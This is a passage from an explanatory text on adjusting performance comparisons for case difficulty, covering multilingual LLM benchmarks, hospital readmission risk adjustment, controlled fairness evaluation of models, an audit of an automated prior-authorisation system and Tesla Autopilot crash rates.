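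To detect DIF, an analyst needs items that are equally hard for both groups, called *anchors*. The analyst uses the anchors to estimate how far apart the groups are in ability, then looks for items on which the gap is larger or smaller. In the next example, the same models answer four questions in English and in Swahili. The difficulties are those an analyst would estimate by assuming that each model is equally able in both languages.

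| | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Swahili | Shift | Shift beyond that of the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (anchor) | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Question 2 (anchor) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Question 3 (anchor) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The analyst attributes the anchors' shift of 1 unit to the models' weaker Swahili and subtracts it from every question. Question 4 still has a shift of 1.5 units, perhaps because the translator chose an obscure word.

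Few researchers have applied this to AI. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) called the systematic use of item response theory to find bias in language models "still nascent". In one of the larger attempts, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave about 100 models two tests translated from English, one with 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages and the other with 400 multiple-choice exam questions in 7. As anchors, they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages.

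On average, 48.3% of the other arithmetic problems and 31.8% of the other exam questions showed significant DIF relative to English. The share of these exam questions with DIF was 21% in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. Among items with DIF, the shift was large enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. The difficulty rankings of scientific questions agreed better across languages than those of other questions, but DIF was most common in science, technology and mathematics (45.1%) and least common in the humanities (23.5%).

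Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected items. That would make a translated test more consistent, but it would not show whether the whole test had become harder.

### A harder test or a worse model

Suppose translation makes every item harder by the same amount, c. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and

ability − (difficulty + c) = (ability − c) − difficulty

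The left side describes a test that is harder in Swahili, and the right side describes a model that is worse at Swahili. Both give the same chance of a correct answer on every item, so no number of answers can distinguish them. In the example above, the anchors' shift of 1 unit might come from clumsy translation of the whole test, but the analyst subtracts it as if it came from the models. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes the same problem for groups of people. The analyst cannot separate DIF from a difference in ability without knowing that some item is free of DIF or making another assumption in its place.

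Dhar and colleagues chose anchors by their ranks, but this does not solve the problem, because the ranks stay the same if every item becomes harder by the same amount. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that matching ability across languages is "ill-defined", since language itself affects how well the models perform.

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) assumed that a question is equally hard in every language, so that any difference in results counts as a difference in the model's ability. They tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages. On questions that required no local knowledge, the models' estimated ability was on average 0.79 units lower in the local language than in English. A drop of that size would reduce a 70% chance of a correct answer to 51%. The gap was 0.37 units for French and averaged 1.22 for Telugu and Nepali.

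Someone who assumed instead that the models were equally able in both languages could report the same 0.79 units as extra difficulty in the translations. The gap may well come partly from ability and partly from difficulty, but the answers alone are not enough to work out how much comes from each.

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that, in 98% of comparisons, using the local language instead of English helped models more, or hurt them less, on questions about local culture than on general questions. They infer that the local language gives models better access to cultural knowledge. Comparing the gap between local-language and English results across the two kinds of question removes the effect of a model's general weakness in the local language, but not the effect of translation. The general questions were originally in English, and the cultural ones were originally in the local language.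 If translation makes questions harder, it lowers local-language results on the general questions and English results on the cultural ones. Both effects exaggerate the local language's relative advantage on cultural questions.

That advantage averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.95 units, depending on how well resourced the language was. Translation could explain all of it only if each direction added about a third of a unit or more. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions, so a large effect from those translations is less likely.

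### Changing the translation

An experiment can show how much of a performance gap between languages depends on the translation. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same questions in English, in an existing human translation and in a new translation by a language model.

| | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, a reading comprehension test | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
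| XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The new translation removed 3.6 points of the 4.7-point gap between English and the other languages on Belebele, and 5.9 points of the 10-point gap on XNLI. More than half of each gap therefore depended on the test's wording. An evaluator who assumed that the questions were equally hard in every language would have attributed both gaps entirely to the models.

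But the human translations weren't necessarily bad. A language model may write in a style that is easy for other models but that speakers of the language would rarely use. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* warns that a test translated by a model can therefore show a small gap where a human translation would show a larger one. The better translation is the one closer to what users write, and accuracy scores can't show which one that is.

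Other studies conflict on whether machine translation lowers scores. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, every model's average score was 2% to 34% lower with machine translation than with human translation. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) gave two models questions from PISA, the international school tests, in 43 languages. Their accuracy was no lower on machine translations than on human ones.

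### Human speakers as anchors

Native speakers who answer the same translated questions can provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. Suppose a model's chance of answering a typical question correctly falls from 73% in English to 50% in Swahili, a drop of about 1 in log-odds, and English speakers have a 90% chance on the English version. If Swahili speakers also have a 90% chance on theirs, the translation is no harder and the whole drop comes from the model. If they have a 77% chance, which is also about 1 lower in log-odds, the translation accounts for the whole drop.

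*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared human participants with GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the same test in several languages. People did significantly better than the models, except that GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian were about as accurate as the human participants. If uneven translation were the only reason for the models' uneven results, the gap between the models and people should have been similar in every language. The two exceptions suggest that it was not, although the lack of a significant difference in one language is weak evidence that the gap varied.

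Using human scores to measure difficulty assumes that the groups of people are equally able. If the Swahili-speaking volunteers had less schooling than the English-speaking ones, they might score lower on exam questions for that reason. The translation would then look harder than it is, and the evaluator would blame it for some of the models' own weakness. Testing bilingual people on both versions would reduce this problem, but few are equally fluent in both languages. A question can also be easy for people and hard for software for reasons unrelated to language. The same concern applies to using human crash rates to measure how dangerous a driverless car's roads are.

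### Mislabelled recordings

A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on past failures can still mislead if the labels are wrong. In the transcription example from the first section, the system errs on 5% of quiet recordings and 30% of noisy ones in both groups, and adjusting for noise removes the difference between the groups' error rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 recordings, and the person who sorts them puts a random 20% of each group's recordings in the wrong category.

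| | Labelled quiet | Errors | Error rate | Labelled noisy | Errors | Error rate | Rate on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 740 | 42 | 5.7% | 260 | 33 | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Group 2 | 440 | 52 | 11.8% | 560 | 148 | 26.4% | 19.1% |

The adjusted gap is 10 percentage points, although the system treats the two groups identically. With correct labels, both groups would have a rate of 17.5% on an even mix. With the faulty labels, the adjustment removes only about a fifth of the raw 12.5-point gap.

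The gap remains because the "noisy" category contains a different mix of recordings in each group. Group 1 has so few noisy recordings that mislabelled quiet ones make up 180 of the 260 in the category, compared with 80 of the 560 in group 2. Collecting more recordings would not help, because they would be mislabelled in the same way.

Checking a sample of the labels by hand would help. If the evaluator learns that 20% are wrong, they can work back to the true error rates. In group 1, 26% of recordings have the noisy label, which is what one would expect if 10% were truly noisy (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%). Let q be the error rate on truly quiet recordings and h the rate on truly noisy ones. The errors in the table then give

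720q + 20h = 42

180q + 80h = 33

The solution is q = 5% and h = 30%. The same calculation for group 2 gives the same two rates, so the gap disappears.

This correction works only if the mislabelling is unrelated to the system's errors. It fails if, for example, someone labels a recording as noisy because the transcript is garbled, since they are inferring the difficulty from the failure that the difficulty is supposed to explain.

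### Poverty and unrecorded illness

The bills that hospitals send to Medicare have a similar weakness, because they describe patients' health only roughly. *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Cher, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) examines whether poverty predicts readmission after surgery mainly because poor patients are sicker than the bills show.

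They used two sets of records from Michigan: Medicare claims for 29,710 patients, and a clinical registry of 25,941 patients, for which trained nurses had extracted information from medical records. Unlike the claims, the registry included how far patients could manage daily life without help and a standard grade of their physical health, both assessed before the operation. The table shows how much more likely dual-eligible patients were than other patients to return within 30 days, in percentage points.

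| Adjusted for | Medicare claims | Clinical registry |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and type of operation | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus other illnesses | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus the two assessments | – | 0.6 |

The last figure is not statistically significant. Poor patients were in worse health before surgery in ways that claims do not record. Only 77% of them could live independently, compared with 91% of the others. Cher and colleagues conclude that dual eligibility had been a proxy for unmeasured illness.

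That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence does not rule out a separate effect of poverty. The registry had only 1,608 dual-eligible patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the last estimate (−1.0 to 2.2 points) includes the estimate from claims. The gap was also smaller in the registry than in claims before any adjustment for illness, perhaps because the registry counted only returns to the same hospital. The comparison within the registry is stronger evidence, because better measures of health accounted for 1.4 of the 2.0 points there.

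The result complicates both sides of the dispute about social adjustment. If poor patients are more likely to have illnesses that the records miss, adjusting for poverty could make a comparison between hospitals fairer, even if poverty had no effect of its own. But recording those illnesses would be more accurate, and would not lower expectations for poor patients who are healthy.

Social factors can still matter when better clinical data are available. Roberts, Colacci and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment*, studied 544,805 admissions in Ontario, using a formula that already included laboratory tests. Adding disability, homelessness and neighbourhood disadvantage barely improved the predictions. It changed no hospital's classification as average, better or worse for deaths or for readmission within 7 days, but it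 changed the classification of 5 of 23 hospitals for readmission within 30 days, possibly because life at home has more time to affect a patient over the longer period.

### The constant risk fallacy

Difficulty labels can distort a comparison more when each hospital or company applies them differently. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes two hypothetical hospitals that each give equally good care to 7,000 equally ill patients, of whom 1,500 die. One hospital records all of its patients' other illnesses. The other omits many of them, so its patients look healthier than they are and the formula predicts only 743 deaths there. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths is 2.02, compared with 1.00 at the first hospital. Adjustment makes it look twice as deadly, even though the unadjusted comparison was fair.

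Statisticians use the term *constant risk fallacy* for the mistake of assuming that a recorded trait carries the same risk everywhere. It can arise even when the records are accurate. For example, an emergency admission usually means that a patient is seriously ill. If one hospital also admits many people with minor problems as emergencies, a formula that adjusts for emergency admissions predicts too many deaths there, and the hospital looks better than it is.

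Mohammed and colleagues tested whether each patient trait had the same relationship with death at four English hospitals. Sex and neighbourhood poverty did, but recorded illness and emergency admission did not. The hospital with the lowest adjusted death ratio also recorded the most diagnoses per patient. As all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses, the differences in how recorded illness related to death faded. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day varied from about 10% to 20% across the hospitals, and those patients were less than half as likely to die as the ones who stayed.

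The relationship can also vary between hospitals because care really differs, for example if one hospital treats its sickest patients badly. No statistical test can distinguish these explanations, so someone has to investigate how each hospital admits patients and records their illnesses.

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied in *Monitoring mortality* for the research unit whose method had been criticised. They accepted that poor coding affects the ratios but argued that the question is by how much. They also objected that the two-hospital example was extreme and used artificial data. Four hospitals are too few to establish the size of the distortion across England, but they are enough to show that analysts should check for it.

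Mohammed and colleagues suggest that a measure of difficulty is risky if its recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age would stay the same, but the number of recorded diagnoses might not. An evaluator could apply the same test to AI systems. For transcription software, a vendor's own "poor audio" tag depends on which vendor applies it, so a signal-to-noise ratio calculated the same way for every vendor would be a safer measure.

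*Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* applies this reasoning in a formula that uses routine blood tests and vital signs to estimate the risk of death. Two identical unconscious stroke patients can get different diagnoses if one doctor writes "stroke" and another writes "syncope" (fainting), but their blood test results would normally be the same.

People who see doctors more often also accumulate more diagnoses, so they appear sicker in the records. *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment* covered about 5.2 million Medicare patients in 306 American regions. An illness index corrected for the number of visits explained regional death rates better than the standard index did.

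### Inflated coding

Hospitals can benefit from recording more illness, because extra diagnoses raise the formula's expected number of readmissions. Suppose a hospital has 200 readmissions and its expected number is also 200. If more thorough coding raises the expected number to 220, the ratio of actual to expected readmissions falls from 1.00 to 0.91, although the same patients came back.

Coding did change around the time of Medicare's readmission penalties. Just after Congress created the program, Medicare began to let hospitals list up to 24 other conditions per patient, up from 8, according to the commentary *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Does It Do Any Good* (2019). *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) attributes the change to a new technical standard for electronic claims, and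 concludes that the fall in adjusted readmission rates was illusory or overstated because patients with more diagnoses on record looked sicker. Some of the decline that Banerjee and colleagues found at both safety-net and other hospitals may therefore be due to coding. MedPAC, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, has also asked how much of the decline reflects coding rather than sicker patients.

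The new standard applied to every hospital, but the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that the number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the penalties and by 20% in a control group. The researchers could not tell how much of this was an attempt to game the system. Some patients may really have been sicker, and hospitals may previously have recorded too few diagnoses.

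Re-estimating the formula each year limits the benefit of inflated coding. If every hospital doubled its diagnoses, each diagnosis would predict less additional risk, and the ratios would stay about the same. But a hospital that adds more diagnoses than its peers still gains. An AI company that labels its own hard cases could relabel millions of them by changing the threshold in its software.

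## Can an adjusted gap be blamed on the system?

Even with an accurate measure of difficulty, the presence or absence of a gap after adjustment is not enough to determine whether the system is at fault. Pfohl and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, examined which conclusions hold under which assumptions about how the groups differ.

### Unequal results from the best possible model

The best possible model gives each person the true probability of the outcome among people with the same inputs. It still makes errors, which Petersen and colleagues call irreducible. Suppose the best possible model for diagnosing a disease from medical records is wrong for 5% of patients with clear records and 40% of patients with ambiguous ones. Group 1 has 800 patients with clear records and 200 with ambiguous ones, and group 2 has 400 and 600. The error rates are 12% for group 1 and 26% for group 2, and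 no model using the same records could do better for either group.

Pfohl and colleagues study settings that differ in what varies between the groups. The best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of them.

| Setting | What differs between the groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but the same inputs imply the same risk in both groups | Group 2 smokes more, and smoking is equally dangerous for everyone |
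| Outcome shift | The risk that the same inputs imply | Both groups smoke equally, but group 2 also breathes asbestos at work, which nobody records |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but people with the outcome look alike in both groups, as do people without it | Flu is more common in group 2 but causes the same symptoms |
| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows itself | Heart attacks are equally common, but fewer patients in group 2 have chest pain |

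Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once, which the researchers call a complex shift. In their models, unrecorded circumstances that vary between groups, such as the asbestos, affect the inputs or the outcome, but group membership itself does not cause illness.

### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose *controlled evaluation* to find out whether one of these differences explains a gap. This method compares a group's results with those of the whole population after reweighting the population to resemble the group.

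The evaluator first chooses a control variable v, which can be the inputs, the outcome or the model's risk score. Each person j in the population then gets a weight equal to the probability that someone with their value of v belongs to group a:

wⱼ = P(group a | vⱼ)

If mⱼ is the measure of performance for person j, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, then

Mₐ = Σ wⱼ mⱼ / Σ wⱼ

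Tₐ = (average of m in group a) − Mₐ

Mₐ is the performance the population would have with the group's mix of v, and Tₐ is the part of the group's difference that this mix does not explain.

In the diagnosis example, the two groups together have 1,200 clear records with 60 errors and 800 ambiguous records with 320 errors. The overall error rate is 19%, so group 2's rate of 26% is 7 points higher. Group 2 supplied a third of the clear records and three-quarters of the ambiguous ones, so these fractions are the weights. The reweighted population has 60 × 1/3 + 320 × 3/4 = 260 errors among 1,000 records, or 26%. This equals group 2's rate, so T is zero and the mix of records explains all 7 points.

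For an error rate, this is indirect standardisation with the result reported as a difference instead of a ratio. M is the expected rate, and the whole population is the standard. The new part is the analysis of when each control should bring T to zero.

| Setting | Controls that explain the gap if the model ignores group membership | Controls that explain the gap if the model uses group membership and is the best possible |
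|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs; also risk scores if the model is the best possible | Inputs or risk scores |
| Label shift | Outcomes | Risk scores |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | None of the three | Risk scores |

Under label shift, controlling for the outcome works because sick people in both groups have the same symptoms. Suppose a flu model that ignores group membership misses 20% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 10% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 have flu, the overall error rates are 6.5% and 11%, and the whole gap comes from the difference in how common flu is. If the model also uses group membership, it will give people in group 2 higher scores than people in group 1 with the same symptoms. This makes its predictions more accurate, but it now tends to catch a larger share of sick people in group 2 than in group 1 and wrongly flag a larger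 share of healthy people, so controlling for the outcome no longer removes the gap.

Controlling for the risk score works if the scores are calibrated in each group, as they are for the best possible model that uses group membership. The adjusted true positive rate also relies on this calibration. If a model uses group membership but is imperfect, none of the three controls is guaranteed to explain the gap.

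### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data in which they knew how the groups differed. For each setting they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. For models that weren't given group membership, controlling for the inputs removed the gap only under covariate shift or when the groups' inputs barely overlapped, and controlling for the outcome removed it only under label shift. Controlling for the outcome never removed the gap for models that were given group membership. Adding group membership as an input improved predictions in every setting except those where controlling for the inputs had removed the gap.

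These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they cannot show which kind of shift is common in practice, so the researchers also used California records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. Outcomes differed widely by race and ethnicity. In the income data, 50% of white people earned more than $50,000, compared with 20% of Hispanic people.

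Inputs such as education, occupation and hours worked explained more of the performance differences in the income task than the corresponding inputs did in the insurance task. Adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but the income predictions only slightly. People with the same recorded traits therefore seem to have different chances of having public insurance depending on their race or ethnicity. The survey data do not show why, and their true causal structure is unknown.

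One result in the income task may reflect a fault in the model. People in the "Other" category, which combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, did not have the same chance of a high income as everyone else with the same risk score. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the first model may have fitted the category badly because only 8,910 of about 950,000 people were in it.

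### A bad model can pass the test

Controlled evaluation can mislead when the model is worse than it could be. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it does not necessarily distinguish errors caused by a poor model from errors that even the best model would make. Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs have the same risk in either group. A model that ignores group membership also gives them the same prediction, so its error rate for them is the same in both groups, and it passes the test that controls for inputs however bad it is. If the model fails on inputs that mostly one group has, the test attributes those failures to that group's case mix.

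Suppose a hospital company builds a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and trains it almost entirely on records from city clinics. Rural clinics use a different format that the model cannot interpret, so it gives every rural patient a 30% risk, which is the correct average for that group. The rest of the record would show that a fifth of these patients have a 90% risk and the others a 15% risk. With an alert threshold of 50%, the model flags no rural patients and is wrong about the 30% who deteriorate. The best possible model would flag the high-risk fifth and be wrong about 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 15% = 14% of rural patients.

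Group 1 has 900 city records and 100 rural records, and group 2 has 300 city records and 700 rural records. Both models have an error rate of 6% on city records.

| | Error rate, rural records | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 2 | Raw gap | T for group 2, controlling for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's model | 30% | 8.4% | 22.8% | 14.4 points | 0 |
| Best possible model | 14% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 4.8 points | 0 |

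Two-thirds of the company's raw gap comes from its failure to read rural records, yet both models pass the test with the same result. Among group 2's rural patients, 210 deteriorate without an alert, and the best model would have caught 126 of them. Adjusting for the format of the record also introduces included-variable bias, because the format does not justify the missed alerts.

Controlling for risk scores would not expose the fault either. The company's model gives every rural patient a score of 30%, and in both groups 30% of rural patients deteriorate, so the score corresponds to the same risk in each. Pfohl and colleagues note that poorly fitted models with severe fairness problems can also pass this test.

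To detect the fault, the evaluator needs a better model to compare with the company's. They could train a second model on more rural records, or measure how quickly errors fall as they add such records, as Petersen and colleagues recommend. If the rural error rate falls from 30% to 16%, the company could have avoided at least 14 points of it. If it stays at 30%, that is weaker evidence that the errors were unavoidable, because the second model may also be far from the best possible. Pfohl and colleagues leave separating the two kinds of error to future work.

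### When a gap remains

An adjusted gap above zero can appear even when the model isn't at fault. If workers in group 2 breathe asbestos that nobody records, a model that doesn't use group membership will underestimate their risk, and controlling for smoking will leave a gap. The developer might reduce the gap by asking patients about their jobs. But if the hospital never collected that information, or the law prevents the developer from using group membership, others bear much of the responsibility.

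Treatment can also create a gap. Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that a model can seem to overestimate risk for people who received an effective treatment. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of the patients in each of two groups would die without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. If 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are treated, 24% of group 1 and 34% of group 2 will die. The model then appears to overestimate the risk by 16 points for group 1 and only 6 for group 2. This gap comes from unequal treatment, since the model's predictions were equally good for both groups.

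Neher and Wolfson correct for this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of outcomes among untreated patients with a model of who gets treated, and the estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is correct. The method requires records of treatment and the reasons for it.

The records can also be missing people. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. If the true risk were 40% in both groups, the records would show 29% and 17%. A model that fitted those records perfectly would underestimate the risk for everyone, especially the second group. An evaluator who tested it on the same kind of records would not detect the error without outside knowledge of how people came to be in the data.

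### Overlap and the reference population

Controlled evaluation works only when different groups include people with similar inputs. Suppose that in the hospital example group 1 had only city records and group 2 had only rural ones. To match group 2, the evaluator would give every city record a weight of 0 and every rural record a weight of 1. The reweighted population would then be group 2 itself, so T would be zero for any model. Some medical images may come close to this, because software can recognise a patient's race from them.

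An evaluator could instead reweight one group to match the other, but the result can then be as unstable as the adjusted true positive rate. If group 1 had only five rural records and the evaluator reweighted them to match group 2's 700, each of the five would count as 140 people. Pfohl and colleagues prefer a version in which each weight is a probability, so none can exceed 1.

The drawback of that stability is that the comparison population includes the group under examination. Suppose a different model has an error rate of 40% on group 2's rural records and 20% on group 1's. It serves group 2 much worse on the same kind of record. But group 2 has 700 of the 800 rural records, so the pooled rate is 37.5%, and T is only 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 points for group 2 and −1.75 for group 1. Direct standardisation to an even mix of city and rural records would give a gap of 10 points. The model's errors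 are the same in both calculations, so an evaluator should choose the reference population before seeing the results and report the gaps within each type of record.

A third method, by Tiffany Cai and colleagues, compares two groups only where their inputs overlap. Pfohl and colleagues tried it on their simulated data and got broadly similar results. The method avoids extreme weights but leaves out people whose inputs appear in only one group. If the model fails mainly on those people, the comparison will not show it.

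### Small groups

A group's total size can make its true positive rate seem more reliable than it is. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, points out that only people who have the outcome count towards this rate. A group of 300 patients in which 5% have the outcome provides 15 usable cases, so one more missed case lowers the rate by almost 7 points.

Some measures also change systematically with the size of the group. Expected calibration error is the average difference between predicted and actual rates across bands of predicted risk. Chance alone makes these differences larger when the bands contain few people. According to *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, this makes the measure unsuitable for comparing subgroups, since equally well-calibrated predictions can give different values in samples of different sizes.

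Small samples are a particular problem when evaluators look for failures in groups that nobody specified in advance. Neher and Wolfson look for such groups with a tree that repeatedly splits patients at the point where predictions and outcomes diverge most. When they applied it to six models that predicted deaths in a heart attack trial, age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. Because the method can produce very small groups with unstable results, they recommend checking whether the pattern remains when the smallest groups are left out.

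### Measures that are not averages

Adjustment is simplest when a measure's overall value is an average of its values for parts of the data, as with an error rate. The area under the curve (AUC), one of the most widely used measures of predictive models, is not such an average. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) explains that the AUC cannot be calculated for each person separately because it depends on pairs of people.

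Consider two groups, each with 10 sick people and 10 healthy people.

| | Score of every sick person | Score of every healthy person | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The model ranks people perfectly within each group, so both group AUCs are 1. But the overall AUC also covers pairs from different groups, and every sick person in group 1 scores lower than every healthy person in group 2. These are 100 of the 400 possible pairs, so the overall AUC is 0.75, which no weighted average of the group AUCs could give. A hospital that used the scores to allocate 20 beds would give them all to group 2, half to people who were healthy. An evaluator who compared only the group AUCs would miss this. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) separates the two kinds of pair to show where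 the bad rankings occur.

Controlled evaluation can still work for the AUC, because it reweights people before calculating the measure instead of averaging results afterward. In the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, the AUC followed the same pattern as the other measures.

Odds ratios from logistic regression have a related problem called *non-collapsibility*. Suppose a system's error rates for groups 1 and 2 are 20% and 50% on easy cases, and 50% and 80% on hard cases. The odds ratio is 4 for both easy and hard cases. If half of each group's cases are hard, the overall error rates are 35% and 65%, and the odds ratio is about 3.4. Adjusting for difficulty therefore raises the odds ratio from 3.4 to 4, even though the groups have the same case mix and there is no confounding to remove. The difference in error rates is 30 percentage points before and after adjustment. To measure how much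 of a gap is due to case mix, an evaluator should convert the regression's results back into rates.

### An audit of insurance approvals

Many American health insurers require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested a system that uses language models to read patients' records and apply the insurer's guidelines. The system recommends either approving the request or passing it to a person for further review, and never recommends a denial. All three researchers work for Anterior, which sells the system.

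Selvaraj and colleagues used 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed, and counted an error whenever the system disagreed with the nurse. The system approved 230 requests that the nurse would have passed on and passed on 203 that the nurse would have approved, an overall error rate of 6%. The cases fell under 27 guidelines, some of which led to more errors than others. To adjust for this, they fitted a logistic regression with a separate term for each guideline and converted the results into standardised error rates.

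They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points in either direction. They concluded that there was no meaningful difference if the whole 95% confidence interval for a gap lay within the tolerance, and that there was one if the interval lay entirely outside it. Any other result was inconclusive. They also required at least an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. This approach is stricter than checking for statistical significance, because even a large difference can easily fail to reach significance in a small sample.

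The last two columns show the largest gap, in either direction, that the confidence intervals allow. The adjusted figures are the widest from three versions of the regression.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Largest raw gap | Largest adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Ages 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
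| Lower and higher economic status, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |

The audit supports the conclusion that error rates for the first three pairs differ by less than 5 points. It was inconclusive for race, as Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge. The records did not state the patient's race in 87% of cases. Only 164 patients were identifiably non-white, with about 11 errors among them. The raw interval for race just fits within the tolerance, but the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

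A tolerance of 5 points is large for a system with a 6% error rate. The audit could report no meaningful difference even if one group had an error rate of 4% and another 8.5%, more than twice as high. Adding the two kinds of error together may also hide a disparity, because their consequences differ. If the system wrongly approved 5% of one group's requests and needlessly delayed 1%, and these figures were reversed for another group, both groups would have an error rate of 6%.

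The adjustment for guidelines has the same weakness as in the rural records example. If the system misread a guideline for a treatment that mostly women need, the regression would attribute the extra errors to the guideline. A large effect of this kind is unlikely for sex, because the unadjusted error rates for women and men were also close. The unadjusted rates offer less reassurance about race. The audit checked that most guidelines had cases from both groups, but it counted a guideline even if each group had only one case.

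The audit also depends on the nurses' decisions. If nurses too often sent one group's requests for further review and the system did the same, the audit would record no errors. Detecting this would require a second review by people who did not know the patient's group, or evidence of which patients needed the treatment.

Anterior's employees chose the tolerance, the groups and the standard for an error, and the company benefits from a favourable result. They published enough detail for readers to see that the evidence on race was weak, and they call for routine independent audits. An outside auditor with access to the same cases could apply a narrower tolerance, separate the two kinds of error and obtain patients' race from another source.

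## Which humans should driverless cars be compared with?

The audit of insurance approvals used nurses' decisions as its standard. Evaluators of driverless cars also usually compare them with people, using the crash rate of human drivers as a *benchmark*. That rate varies greatly with where, when and how people drive. Researchers have developed detailed adjustments for these differences, but they still have to choose which human drivers to compare the cars with.

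### Freeway miles and Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises, which engineers classify as Level 2 automation. Manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, is Level 1. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) compared the two using Tesla's quarterly safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot on.

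But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways. An earlier study tracked 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual miles. In a national study of about 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways.

Tesla did not publish crash rates by type of road, so Goodall borrowed this ratio. If f is the crash rate on freeways, the rate elsewhere is 2.01f, and

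overall rate = f × (freeway share) + 2.01f × (share on other roads)

In early 2021 the Autopilot rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is the Autopilot crash rate on freeways, setting 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f equal to 23.9 gives f = 22.3. With the national mix of 28% freeway driving, the overall Autopilot rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3, or about 38.5. The manual rate only rises from 48.8 to about 49, because the manual drivers' mix was already close to the national one. The adjustment therefore reduces the gap between the Autopilot and manual rates in that quarter from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters the gap shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

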